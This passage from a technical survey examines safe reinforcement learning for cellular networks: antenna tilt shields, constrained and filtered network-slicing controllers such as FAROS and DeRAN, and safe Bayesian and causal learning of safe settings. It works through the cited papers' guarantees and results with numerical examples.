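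If its predictions were exact, the filter would always choose an action whose next reading is at least as good as the one from the best baseline's action. Real predictions have errors, and choosing the proposal with the best prediction favours those whose risk is underestimated. If the learner's action is worse than the baseline's by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the filter picks the worse action 24% of the time. The published version doesn't require the learner's proposal to look better by any minimum margin. Requiring a margin of at least 0.1 would reduce the error rate in this example to below 2%.

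Checking only the next reading also misses delayed harm, since a tilt that improves that reading can leave the antenna badly placed for the evening rush. Safety is judged only relative to the baseline, so if a new building makes the old rules fail, a learner that fails equally badly still counts as safe.

The gradual method has a different weakness in that it can hand control to a learner that has not improved. Its comparisons offer some protection, since a poor learner lowers the average reward and the transfer stalls. But they measure the combined reward of the learner and the baseline, and early on the baseline makes most of the decisions. If the rewards merely fluctuate around a constant level, half the comparisons succeed, and the baseline loses control after about 40 episodes. Since $k$ can only fall, the baseline never regains control, so the method would offer no protection if retraining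 made the learner worse a year later.

Aumayr and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor becomes less accurate on data unlike its training data. They report that a predictor trained on records from a real network performed similarly well, but give no figures. In related work from the same year, *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020) learned an improved policy from a baseline's logs instead of filtering a learner that explores.

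### Many cells at once

Both Ericsson designs make decisions for each cell separately. In one cell's model, a neighbour's tilt changes appear random, and their probabilities shift as the neighbour learns. Two neighbouring cells' shields could each assess their own cell correctly and still allow a pair of downtilts that opens a coverage gap between the cells. A joint shield would have to check every combination of actions, and three actions in each of 21 cells give more than 10 billion combinations at every step.

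Developers have mostly dealt with this through the reward. In the Malaga trial, reported in its June 2021 Mobility Report, Ericsson scored each tilt change by its effect on the cell and its closest neighbours. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Q-Networks for Antenna Tuning* (2023) extends the objective to the signal quality of the entire network. Each cell is an agent, and a graph records which cells are related. This encourages cells to cooperate, but the shared reward can still rise when a tilt change leaves a coverage hole in one street and improves signals elsewhere.

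Other researchers search for good settings in software before changing real antennas. In *Data-driven Optimization and Transfer Learning for Cellular Network Antenna Configurations*, Benzaghta, Geraci and colleagues (2025) modelled an operator's London network with ray tracing, which simulates how radio signals reflect off buildings. They tuned tilts and beamwidths together in this model and more than doubled the data rates of the worst-served 10% of users, compared with a standard configuration. They could also reuse data from one scenario to find good settings in another without collecting a new initial dataset.

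Xu and colleagues use language models for a similar task. One model proposes tilts and beamwidths for all base stations from a list of settings the antennas support, a ray tracer computes the results, and a second model looks for causes of poor coverage and suggests what to try next. The program keeps the best configuration found so far. The goal is to minimize the share of users whose signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio is below a threshold. In simulations of real urban areas, the method left a smaller share of users below the threshold than the methods it was compared with. However, the phones stay in fixed positions throughout, so a configuration that works in the morning could fail at night.

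A bad trial in such a search wastes computing time but drops no phone calls. Whether the final configuration works on the real network still depends on how well the software predicts the effect of a change. Qin, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Large-Scale Wireless Network Planning, Operation and Optimization*, tested such predictions on a live network. They trained a model on more than a billion signal reports from phones in 3,503 cells of one Chinese city. During two later rounds of data collection, some cells in the city had new antenna settings, and the model had to predict their coverage from those settings and the signals of surrounding cells.

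They measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions explain. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For five kinds of change, including mechanical and electrical tilt, the model reached 0.60 to 0.80, while the strongest competing method reached 0.37 to 0.48. This is a clear advance on what a tilt filter could have used in 2020. But even at 0.80, the typical error is 45% of the signal's natural spread, and at 0.60 it is 63%.

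Ray tracing did much worse in a related test on base stations at entirely new sites. The ray tracer, which Benzaghta and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also use, had an $R^2$ of -0.71, worse than predicting the average. Qin and colleagues explain that ray tracing needs detailed building shapes, material properties and calibration at each site. Their own model's average error at those sites was 5.7 dB, more than the 4.3 dB that the phone at the cell's edge loses when the antenna tilts from 3° to 9°. A new site is harder to predict than a changed tilt, but an operator should still measure either tool's error on past tilt changes before using it as a safety check.

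Another option is to mix real and simulated experience. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks* (2026) trains a tilt learner on records from both the physical network and its digital twin. Collecting a live record takes as long as the interval between two tilt changes, so replacing live records with simulated ones saves time but introduces the twin's errors into training.

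### Live use since 2021

Learned tilt control has meanwhile become a product. Rakuten Symphony's *AI models in production* (2024) describes a reinforcement learner that had been setting tilts in Rakuten Mobile's Japanese network for two years. It made changes daily, whereas engineers had made them weekly. The company reports that successful handovers rose from 97% to 99% and that spectral efficiency, the amount of data sent per unit of radio spectrum, improved by 25%. The article also claims that spectral efficiency doubled, so it is unclear which figure is correct.

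Investing News Network's *Verizon and Ericsson partner to transform AI-native Autonomous Networks*, a reposted company release, describes a US field deployment of Ericsson's cell shaper, an rApp that raised downlink throughput by up to 8.9%, a best case rather than an average. According to Ericsson's product listing, the program uses reinforcement learning to set each cell's tilt and beamwidth, accounting for the effect on neighbouring cells. The release calls the deployment fully autonomous and closed-loop, meaning that the software applies its own changes, but the listing has "No" under "Closed loop". The two may describe different versions. An operator would need to know which version it was buying, because the autonomous one lacks the safeguard of an engineer approving each change.

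SoftBank (2026) announced a faster system, also from Ericsson, for arenas and other large venues in Japan. It controls massive MIMO antennas, which have many small elements and can reshape their beams electronically. According to RCR Wireless' *SoftBank, Ericsson use AI to optimize massive MIMO coverage* (2026), the software analyses user locations every minute, recognizes event conditions and adjusts the beams horizontally and vertically. At Expo 2025 in Osaka, download speeds during rapid changes in traffic rose from 76.9 to 95.5 Mbps. Neither account describes the system as reinforcement learning. It uses models trained on several coverage configurations, so it may not need to explore by trying out settings on visitors' connections.

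These deployments show that operators will let software reshape live cells daily or even every few minutes, which could not be learned from the simulations of 2020 and 2021. The companies report gains in speed and efficiency, but not how often a change left some customers with worse coverage or how quickly the software reversed it. The logs of a controller that has adjusted tilts daily for two years should contain enough data to calculate both.

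## Limiting violations in network slicing and handover

A slicing controller redistributes radio capacity far more often than a tilt controller moves an antenna. Its decisions affect whether the operator meets its service-level agreements (SLAs) with tenants, the customers who rent slices. These agreements set thresholds for KPIs such as throughput and latency. According to *RSLAQ* (2025), which presents a slicing xApp, a breach can bring financial penalties, damage the operator's reputation and, in sectors such as healthcare, have legal consequences.

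Network slicing divides capacity at two levels. At the start of each time window, the controller sets how many resource blocks each slice receives. Within the window, each slice's scheduler assigns its blocks to individual phones, usually by a simple fixed method. Learning is normally used only at the first level, where the controller must allocate blocks before the window's traffic is known.

No controller can always meet every request. In the earlier example, two slices each ask for 60 of 100 blocks. Researchers working on slicing therefore mostly try to limit how often violations happen.

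### The constrained MDP and its multiplier

A constrained MDP adds a cost and a limit to the usual model. For slicing, the reward might be the negative of the number of blocks used, and the cost might be 1 in every window in which a slice misses its agreement and 0 otherwise. The task is then

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy $\pi$, $J_c$ is the same sum for costs, and $d$ is the limit. With several slices, each can have its own cost and its own limit.

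The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed penalty weight described earlier with one that adjusts during training. It combines reward and cost in one expression,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is called the multiplier, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with some multiplier, for example zero.
2. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
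3. Improve the policy for the combined reward $r - \lambda c$.
4. Estimate the policy's cost $\hat J_c$ and set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\hat J_c - d)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.
5. Return to step 2.

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Without the maximum, the multiplier could become negative and reward the learner for violations.

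Suppose a slice can receive either 40 blocks, which leads to a violation in 2% of windows, or 50 blocks, which never does. The limit is 1%, measured as a plain average per window. The best policy gives 40 blocks in half of the windows and uses 45 on average. Giving 40 blocks saves ten blocks but adds an expected penalty of $0.02\lambda$, so the learner chooses 40 when $\lambda$ is below 500 and 50 when it is above.

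With a step size of 10,000, the multiplier starts at 0 and rises by 100 per round while the learner gives 40 blocks. After six rounds it reaches 600, and the learner switches to 50 blocks. At exactly 500 the two choices are tied, and we assume the learner gives 40. Once the learner switches to 50 blocks, violations stop and the multiplier drops back to 500, so the learner returns to 40 blocks and keeps alternating between the two.

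The violation rate averages exactly 1% over the later rounds, but each policy has a rate of either 2% or zero. An engineer who stops training in a 2% round therefore deploys a controller with twice the permitted rate. The slice also ran at 2% for the first six rounds. A policy that chooses at random between 40 and 50 blocks could stay at 1%, and smaller steps reduce the swings, but a finite training run may not end at 1%.

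Very low limits cause another difficulty because the multiplier is adjusted using observed violations, which are rare. If the limit is one violation in 100,000 windows and each round records 1,000 windows, a policy exactly at the limit produces no violations in 99% of rounds. The multiplier falls in each of those rounds unless it is already zero. In the remaining rounds, the observed rate is at least 100 times the limit, and the multiplier jumps.

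Discounting also makes the mathematical limit differ from the one in the contract. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation 500 windows from now counts less than 1% as much as one today, so a policy can meet a limit on the discounted sum and still perform badly later in the month.

### One learner for each slice

Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues, in *Flexible RAN Slicing in Open RAN with Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the Lagrangian method to a simulated cell that tenants can join or leave. Many earlier methods pooled all tenants of the same type, so a surge in one tenant's traffic could harm the others. This method gives each slice its own learner. The learners take turns choosing from the remaining blocks, and the program shuffles their order at every step. Slices of the same type share a policy, which a new tenant's slice can use without further training.

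The initial goal is to use as few blocks as possible while keeping each slice's expected violations below that slice's threshold. The multiplier update uses a neural network's estimate of the future cost along with the violation rate, and adds an estimate of how the latest policy change would alter that cost.

For the learners to cooperate, each one's cost also includes the violations of the others:

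$$C_s = 0.4\,v_s + 0.6 \sum_{s' \ne s} v_{s'},$$

where $v_s$ is 1 if slice $s$ misses its agreement. (The text describes a learner's own slice as having the larger coefficient, but in the printed formula it has the smaller one.) This weakens the link to the contracts. Take two slices and a cost limit of 1% for each learner. If the first slice has a violation rate of 1.6% and the second has none, the two costs are 0.64% and 0.96%. Both learners meet the limit although the first tenant gets more than 1% violations. To cap every slice at 1% under this formula, an engineer would have to set the cost limit at 0.6%.

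Zangooei and colleagues report 50% better SLA satisfaction, measured in simulation, than other reinforcement learning methods when there are many slices, with 9% more resources. When the number of slices changed, violations were 8% lower and resource use 19% lower, also in simulation. The method is meant to keep violations falling during training, but the learners still explore. Zangooei and colleagues plan to train them on a pilot testbed, a digital twin or a simulator before they control a live network.

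An average limit is also unsuitable for conditions that must hold at every decision, such as the limit on the total number of blocks. *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks* (2021) therefore uses a multiplier for the slices' statistical performance targets and a separate constraint network for limits on each allocation. The learner trains first in a simulator and then on a real LTE testbed.

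### What an average hides

Suppose an agreement allows violations in 1% of windows per month. On 29 days the rate is 0.5%, and on the remaining day it is 15.5%. The monthly average is

$$\frac{29 \times 0.5\% + 15.5\%}{30} = 1\%,$$

so the operator has met the agreement. With one-minute windows, the tenant lost about 7 minutes on each ordinary day and 223 minutes on the bad one. A hospital or a stadium would hardly regard this as equivalent to 14 minutes every day, but a constrained MDP with a limit on the average does.

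Averages over different kinds of traffic have the same weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, compares two policies for splitting a company's traffic between a cheap internet link and a reliable one. A reward based on average throughput favours the policy that sends more traffic over the cheap link, but a reward that accounts for traffic classes favours the one that sends more high-priority traffic over the reliable link.

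A risk-sensitive method replaces the average with a measure of the worst cases. The book recommends reporting the conditional value at risk (CVaR),

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L) = \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid L \ge q_\rho(L)\big],$$

where $L$ is a loss such as latency and $q_\rho(L)$ is the value that the loss stays below with probability $\rho$. If $L$ is the daily violation rate and $\rho$ is 0.9, the CVaR should be the average of the worst tenth of days. In the uneven month, the worst three days average $(15.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 5.5\%$, against 1% in a month that is steady throughout. A CVaR limit of 2% would reject the first and accept the second.

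The formula as printed only works if values do not tie at the threshold. Here 29 days tie at 0.5%, so the condition $L \ge q_\rho(L)$ includes the entire month and the result is 1% again. A standard equivalent avoids the problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L) = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L - \eta, 0)]}{1-\rho} \right\}.$$

The best $\eta$ in the example is 0.5%. Only the bad day exceeds it, by 15 percentage points, which averages to 0.5 points per day over all the days. Dividing this average by 0.1 and adding $\eta$ gives 5.5%.

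This form also helps with training because, for a fixed $\eta$, the expected excess is an ordinary average, which the Lagrangian method can treat as the cost while adjusting $\eta$ along the way. The learner then has to observe how many violations the day has already had, because that number determines how much another violation adds to the excess. It also has few examples from which to learn the tail. The worst tenth of a month is only three days, and a failure that occurs once in three years will probably be missing from the data.

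*SafeSlice* (2025) manages Open RAN slicing with a reward that accounts for the risk of exceeding cumulative latency limits. It also uses a safety layer with a learned cost model to check individual allocations. Because cumulative latency is a total over time, one long outage can be obscured by many short delays, so the reward does not cap the worst cases as a CVaR limit would. The safety layer's checks are reliable only if the cost model is accurate.

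### A filter that removes listed actions

In *FAROS*, Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues (2026) built an action filter for slicing and tested it in a model driven by traffic records from an experimental Open RAN platform. Three learners each control one group of traffic. At every step, a learner has six possible actions. It can leave its group's resources unchanged, raise them by 10% or lower them by 10%, in each case with or without switching scheduler.

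The filter works in five steps:

1. It flags the state as risky if the forecast service quality is too low or a risk score is too high. The forecast looks eight steps ahead, and the risk score rises when the group has few blocks or slow transmission settings.
2. It takes the three actions that the learner rates highest.
3. In risky states, it removes the actions that lower resources. If recent forecasts have been inaccurate, it also removes the option of changing nothing.
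4. It scores the remaining actions by their predicted effect on the next step, the learner's preference and the reliability of the forecast.
5. It replaces the learner's choice if step 3 removed it, or if another action scores higher by at least 0.015.

In risky states, where cutting resources was prohibited, 16.79% of the learners' proposals were cuts, but none were executed. Across all 150,000 decisions, the filter changed 22.61% of proposals.

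These two percentages have different denominators, since only 30,114 of the decisions fell in risky states. The filter changed about 31% of the proposals in those states, or roughly 9,400. It made the other 24,500 or so changes in states where no action was prohibited, because another action had a better score. Most of the filter's changes were therefore meant to increase the predicted reward.

The count of zero forbidden commands follows from step 3 and would hold for any learner. It does not measure how often service was bad. Eftekhari and colleagues describe the result as symbolic enforcement and explicitly not as formal network safety. A simpler filter that only banned resource cuts in risky states also reached zero.

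Recovery, the share of initially risky runs that leave the risky condition within ten steps, is closer to what a tenant would notice:

| Controller | Reward | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without filter | 0.1888 | 65.51% |
| Learner with the ban only | 0.2465 | 80.87% |
| FAROS | 0.2778 | 90.56% |
| Fixed rule | 0.3015 | 97.57% |

The full filter clearly improved on the ban alone, but more than 9% of risky runs still did not recover, even though none of them included a prohibited action.

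The fixed rule in the last row has no learned parameters but uses the same forecast, risk score and thresholds as FAROS. If the risk score is high and quality is forecast to be low or to drop noticeably, it switches the scheduler and adds resources. If only some warning sign is present, it adds resources, and otherwise it changes nothing. Eftekhari and colleagues therefore do not claim that FAROS is better than direct threshold logic.

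This does not show that the rule would win in a real cell. The test model has no shared budget of resource blocks, so one group can gain blocks without taking any from the others, and the reward used in the comparison does not penalize resource use. These conditions clearly favor a rule that never gives blocks back. If three groups shared 99 blocks equally and each added 10%, they would need 109. FAROS lowered resources in 23% of its decisions, which did not improve its reward in this test but could matter in a full cell.

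The model's assumptions also favour both the filter and the rule. In a risky state, cutting resources lowers quality by a preset 0.25 and raises the risk score by 0.60. These numbers are program settings rather than radio measurements, and the filter uses the same equations to score its options. It therefore predicts the test's next step exactly, which no filter in a live network could do.

A separate packet-level simulation supports the direction of these effects. Adding 10% of resources cut the mean delay from 86 to 59 milliseconds, and removing 10% raised it to 119. The simulation tested each command by itself, without the sequence of decisions that FAROS would make.

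Reward is a poor measure of service in this test. When Eftekhari and colleagues shuffled the forecasts so that they no longer matched the traffic, the reward rose from 0.281 to 0.320 while recovery fell from 95.3% to 92.5%. The rule's lead in recovery is therefore better evidence of good service than its lead in reward.

An operator who uses such a filter should record both the proposed and the executed action, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also advises. In FAROS, this record shows that the learner still proposed harmful cuts after training and would control the network less well without the filter.

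### Turning a neural policy into readable rules

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neural policy itself with formulas or if-then rules. Its system, DeRAN, records the decisions of a trained controller, called the teacher, and fits the formulas or rules to imitate it. This process is called distillation.

The formulas do not use raw measurements. Small neural networks first condense these into a few scores between 0 and 1, such as channel quality or the load of a cell. For the slice with low-latency traffic, one distilled formula is equivalent to

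$$z = c_1\,\big(1.74 + 0.62\,c_2 + 1.26\,c_1\big) - 0.74\,c_3,$$

where $c_1$ is the stress on that slice, $c_2$ the load of the slices and $c_3$ the channel quality. A larger $z$ gives the slice a larger share of the blocks. An engineer can see that the share grows faster as stress increases, and that a good channel reduces it.

For handover, the result is a list of conditions that the controller checks in order:

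1. Switch if the target cell's signal score is more than 0.12 above the current cell's and the target's load score is below 0.47.
2. Otherwise, switch if the current signal score is below 0.32 and the target's is above 0.58.
3. Otherwise, switch if the service degradation score is above 0.50, the target's signal score is above 0.63 and its load score is below 0.42.
4. Otherwise, stay.

Reading such a list can reveal behavior that tests might miss. Whenever the second condition holds, the target's signal score is at least 0.26 higher than the current cell's, so the first condition would already have triggered a switch unless the target's load score was 0.47 or more. The second condition therefore only moves phones into a fairly busy cell, and it sets no upper limit on the load. Lu and colleagues intend it to rescue phones whose signal is failing, which may justify the lack of a limit, but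 an operator can now decide whether to add one.

An engineer can check every line of the list but still has to rely on the neural network that computes its scores. That network learned to reproduce the teacher's decisions, and a signal score such as 0.58 has no fixed value in decibels.

### DeRAN's two safeguards

Imitating the teacher does not ensure that an action is allowed, so DeRAN adds two steps. The first uses a simple formula to correct actions that break limits. If the proposed shares for three slices are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, they add up to 1.2, so DeRAN divides each by 1.2. The second step handles throughput and delay targets, which depend on what happens next in the network. A small neural network estimates the risk of a violation. If the estimate is above a threshold, DeRAN finds the most similar past situation in which service stayed within tolerance and repeats the action taken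 then.

Lu and colleagues tested DeRAN on an indoor 5G network with up to 14 phones and a decision every half second. Each controller had five runs of 10,000 decisions, or about 83 minutes each. In the slicing test, the violation rate is the share of phones that missed their target at a given step:

| Controller | Reward relative to teacher | Throughput violations | Delay violations |
|---|---|---|---|
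| Teacher | 100% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| DeRAN | 78.2% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| DeRAN without correction | 76.3% | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| DeRAN without replay | 75.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| DeRAN without either | 62.2% | 17.6% | 15.8% |

DeRAN had less than half the teacher's violations because of its two safeguards. Without them, the distilled formulas had more than twice the teacher's throughput violations and ten times its delay violations. With the same safeguards, the teacher might have had fewer violations than DeRAN while keeping more of its reward, but nobody tested this. The results show that the safeguards work and that replacing the teacher with readable formulas worsens performance.

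In the handover test, DeRAN kept 87% of the teacher's reward. Its delay stayed below 135 milliseconds in 99% of measurements, compared with 172 for the teacher and 265 for DeRAN without replay.

The paper contains no theorem about either safeguard. Only the correction step enforces a limit directly. It provably works for a single limit, because positive shares divided by their sum always add up to 1. With several limits, the program applies the corrections one after another, so a later correction can break an earlier limit. After the division, the shares above are about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. If a later correction raises the last one to a guaranteed minimum of 0.3, the total is 1.05. Ruling this out would require a final check of all limits or a joint calculation.

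DeRAN's replay step comes after the correction and can undo it. A stored action met the limits in force when it was first used, but the operator may have lowered a slice's maximum since then. The description of DeRAN includes no second check.

Replay has no safety proof either. An action with a 20% risk of a violation has an 80% chance of passing its first use and being stored as safe. The most similar past situation may still be quite different from the present one, since there is no stated maximum distance, and the risk estimate can miss a danger entirely. Handover decisions skip the correction step because the only choice is to switch or stay, so no part of DeRAN's handover controller has a safety proof.

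### Cost limits, filters and fixed rules compared

Each approach covers different parts of a guarantee:

| Part | Cost limit | Action filter | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Average violations stay below a limit | Certain commands never run, or shares stay within a total | The controller acts exactly as written |
| Model or data | Usually a simulator | None for limits on the action itself; forecasts and risk scores for the rest | None for the action; tests for its effect on service |
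| Probability and confidence | An expected value, usually without a confidence level | Certain for the listed commands, no bound for service | Certain for the action, no bound for service |
| Period | A long run, once training has converged | Every decision while the filter is on | Every decision |
| Changes that end it | New weights or different traffic | An edited list; for risk-based checks, also drift or false measurements | An edited rule; drift can make it ineffective |

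Only the cost limit sets a requirement for service, which is what the tenant pays for, but it gives the weakest assurance that the requirement will be met. The other two give certainty about commands, but the effect of those commands on service still has to be measured. A constrained learner behind a filter would combine a service target with firm limits on each action, though the operator would still need to test the complete system to quantify violations.

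After retraining, FAROS's ban would still apply to any new policy, but its 90.56% recovery rate would not carry over, because that rate also depends on what the learner proposes when nothing is banned. DeRAN's teacher is meant to keep learning in service, and each new fit can produce different formulas, which an engineer has to read and test again.

A fixed rule doesn't need this work until the network changes. In their survey of Open RAN control, Lu and colleagues consider such rules effective in well-defined conditions but hard to maintain when traffic, goals and constraints keep changing. Testing whether a learned controller copes better with such changes requires comparing it with a good rule. DeRAN's experiments compare it only with its teacher and other distilled policies, and Zangooei and colleagues' headline figures compare only learning methods. Eftekhari and colleagues did include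 a rule in FAROS, and it outperformed learned control.

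## Learning safe settings on a running network

Rules, filters and shields all depend on knowing beforehand which settings are dangerous. At a new site, an operator may have neither that knowledge nor a trusted model. The controller then has to find the safe region by trying settings on the network itself. The safe region is the set of control settings that meet the requirement with at least a stated probability. The controller can limit the risk by starting from a setting known to work and moving outwards in small steps.

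### Predictions with an uncertainty band

A Gaussian process predicts the result of an untried setting from the results at similar settings. It also gives each prediction a standard deviation, which grows with distance from the settings already tried. The engineer supplies a kernel, a formula for how closely the results at two settings should agree.

For antenna tilt, let $q(x)$ be the coverage margin at tilt $x$. This is the share of measured points with enough signal minus the required 95%, in percentage points. A tilt is safe if $q(x) \ge 0$. Suppose that before any reading the engineer assumes a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 2 points and the kernel

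$$\kappa(x,x') = 4\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{32}\right).$$

Dividing by 4 gives the correlation between two tilts, which is 0.97 at a distance of one degree and 0.61 at four degrees. After readings $\mathbf y$ at several tilts, the prediction and its variance at a new tilt are

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf k^{\mathsf T}(\mathbf K + \sigma_n^2 \mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \kappa(x,x) - \mathbf k^{\mathsf T}(\mathbf K + \sigma_n^2 \mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf k.$$

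Here $\mathbf K$ contains the kernel values between each pair of tilts already tried, $\mathbf k$ contains the kernel values between the new tilt and each tilt already tried, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise.

### One step of safe Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization uses such predictions to decide which setting to try next. The safe version restricts the choice to settings whose pessimistic estimate, $\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$, still meets the requirement. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, describe a representative method called SafeOpt. It repeats these steps:

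1. Compute the pessimistic estimate for every setting, and keep those at or above zero plus the settings known to be safe from the start.
2. Among these, find the settings that could turn out to be the best, and those whose result could bring further settings into the safe set.
3. Try the one with the widest uncertainty band.
4. Update the predictions and return to step 1.

Suppose that 3° is known to be safe and an exact measurement there gives a margin of 3 points. With $\beta = 2$, the pessimistic estimate is positive up to 5°. The band is wider at 5° than at 4°, so the controller tries 5° next and measures a margin of 2 points:

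| Tilt | Prediction after one reading | Pessimistic estimate | Prediction after two readings | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4° | 2.91 | 1.92 | 2.57 | 2.40 |
| 5° | 2.65 | 0.77 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 6° | 2.26 | -0.36 | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| 7° | 1.82 | -1.36 | 0.80 | -0.38 |

The second reading lowers the prediction for 6° but narrows its band enough to bring 6° into the safe set. The controller still can't try 7°, although the predicted margin there is positive.

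A theorem guarantees that, with a chosen probability, no SafeOpt trial is unsafe. The theorem requires $q$ to be a sum of kernel-shaped bumps and its norm (a measure of how high and uneven the curve is) to be at most a known number $B$. With exact measurements, setting $\beta = B$ rules out violations entirely, so the example assumes $B = 2$. With noisy measurements, $\beta$ has to be larger.

Zhang and colleagues point out that $B$ is hard to set in practice because the engineer doesn't know the curve in advance. The kernel is just as uncertain. If coverage at this site varies over half the distance the engineer assumed, the 32 in the kernel should be 8. After the first reading, the risk of a violation at 5° is then 13% instead of 0.2%, but the controller still tries 5°. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave SafeOpt a kernel whose distance scale was three times too long. On average,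 more than 10% of its 20 trials were unsafe, whereas none were with the right kernel and a large enough $B$.

### Causal Online Learning

SafeOpt also needs a safe setting to start from, and it treats the network as a black box. Engineers usually know something about cause and effect in the network, for example that processor capacity affects delay but not the reverse. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) uses such knowledge to learn a first safe region from ordinary monitoring records.

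Hammar and colleagues' network runs most base-station functions as software on shared servers. They describe it with a causal graph of 220 variables, including traffic, radio conditions, processor allocations, throughput and power use. Each of the graph's 367 links means that one variable directly influences another. They drew the graph from the network's configuration, but the strength of each influence is unknown.

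In the first phase, the program only observes. It can't simply count how often each setting went well, because whoever chose the settings had reasons. Suppose that traffic is quiet 70% of the time and busy 30%, and that an allocation of 0.6 processor cores meets the requirement in 97% of quiet periods but only 30% of busy ones. An operating rule uses 0.6 cores in 95% of quiet periods and 5% of busy ones. In the records, 0.6 cores meets the requirement 96% of the time, but if the controller always used it, the figure would be

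$$0.7 \times 0.97 + 0.3 \times 0.30 = 77\%.$$

The graph shows which variables need this kind of correction and whether the available measurements are enough to make it. If they are, the program can compute the effect of a setting without trying it. The first safe region contains all such settings whose estimated probability of success is at least $\delta$.

In the second phase, the program intervenes. A Gaussian process starts from the estimates of the first phase and predicts each setting's probability of meeting the requirement. The program tries the setting in the current region with the highest ratio of uncertainty to cost, watches the network for a fixed number of readings, and updates the region to

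$$\hat{\mathcal S} = \{\,u : m(u) - \sqrt{\beta_t}\,s(u) \ge \delta\,\},$$

where $m$ is the prediction and $s$ its standard deviation. It stops when it has spent its budget for interventions.

### What the theorem promises

Hammar and colleagues prove that the estimated region lies within the true safe region with probability at least $\alpha$. They also show that the predictions converge to the true probabilities if the program samples every setting infinitely often. Both results assume independent samples from one distribution and a curve that suits the kernel. The first result also requires bounded noise and a known limit $B$ on the curve's norm. The convergence result holds only if the network's behaviour doesn't change over time, which is rarely true of a live network for long.

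On the testbed, $\delta$ was 0.8 and $\alpha$ was 0.7, so the guarantee was 70% confidence that every setting in the region would meet the requirement in at least 80% of observation periods. A setting that only just qualified could still fail in one period out of five.

The margin in Hammar and colleagues' proof contains the term $300\,\gamma_t \ln^3\!\big(t/(1-\alpha)\big)$, where $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ observations can reveal. At $\alpha = 1$, which they suggest would prevent all unsafe interventions, the margin is infinite and no setting qualifies. Even at $\alpha = 0.7$ and $t = 20$, with $\gamma_t = 1$, the margin is about 149 standard deviations, so a setting with a predicted success probability of 100% would qualify only if its standard deviation were below 0.0013. The region grew within a few interventions in the tests, which suggests that the experiments used a much narrower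 margin than the proof does.

### Results in simulation and on the testbed

The first test was a simulated server whose response time had to stay below 50 milliseconds. Causal Online Learning made an average of 6.1 unsafe interventions while learning the region. Each intervention used at least 0.5 of a budget of 20, so it could make at most 40, and on average at least 15% of its interventions were unsafe. Two constrained reinforcement learning methods made more than 60,000 unsafe interventions, but they were searching for a policy that uses few resources rather than mapping the region.

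The 5G testbed ran four software base stations on two physical servers, with simulated radio links. Before the first intervention, the researchers recorded 168 hours of measurements while varying the traffic and several settings. Records from an operator that rarely changes its settings would be much less informative.

In one scenario, the program set six processor allocations under constant traffic. After each change, throughput had to stay above 5 megabits per second and power use below 95 watts for 20 readings taken 15 seconds apart. The records covered only 0.6 to 1.0 cores, while the program could choose anything from 0.3 to 3 cores. It therefore needed several unsafe interventions to map the region, and the information from the first phase made little difference.

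In the other scenario, the program set the handover threshold, which is the difference in load at which a cell hands a phone over to its neighbour. Jitter (variation in packet delay) had to stay below 3.75 milliseconds. The records covered the whole range of handover thresholds. All the interventions shown for this scenario were safe, and the method was around ten times as sample-efficient as it was without its first phase.

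The efficiency figure of "up to 10 times" comes from this comparison. Hammar and colleagues describe it as an advantage over state-of-the-art methods, but they didn't run the reinforcement learning methods on the testbed, because 60,000 interventions would have taken over 250 hours. They calculate the figure from unsafe interventions and leave out the 168 hours of recording, which is reasonable for an operator who already has suitable records.

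### A wrong graph and shifting traffic

In the processor example, if the graph omits the influence of traffic on the operating rule, the program uses the 96% without correcting for traffic and wrongly includes 0.6 cores in a region that requires 80%. More records would only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong figure. Interventions could correct the error, but they would worsen service for customers.

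Hammar and colleagues checked their graph by testing whether variables that it treats as independent were independent in the measurements. None of the tests clearly contradicted the graph, but such tests can miss weak links, and different graphs can imply the same independences. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the graph is a strong assumption for large networks and suggest that operators update it during maintenance, such as after adding equipment.

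Shifting traffic can make the estimated margins wrong even with the right graph. In the tilt example, suppose an evening crowd lowers every margin by 2.5 points after the two readings. The true margin at 5° is now -0.5, but the Gaussian process still predicts 2 with no uncertainty. Adding the traffic load as an input would help if the controller can measure it, but the controller would then have to learn a separate region for each level of load.

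In a second simulation, Hammar and colleagues raised the load to its maximum within a few steps and made the effect of the settings vary over time. Unsafe interventions rose from 6.1 to 19.8, which is about half or more of all interventions under the same budget. The estimated region followed the changes but shrank to a quarter of its earlier size. The paper still lists an 80% guarantee for this case, although its proof requires samples from a single distribution, which this case no longer provides.

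### Bounding the long-run violation rate
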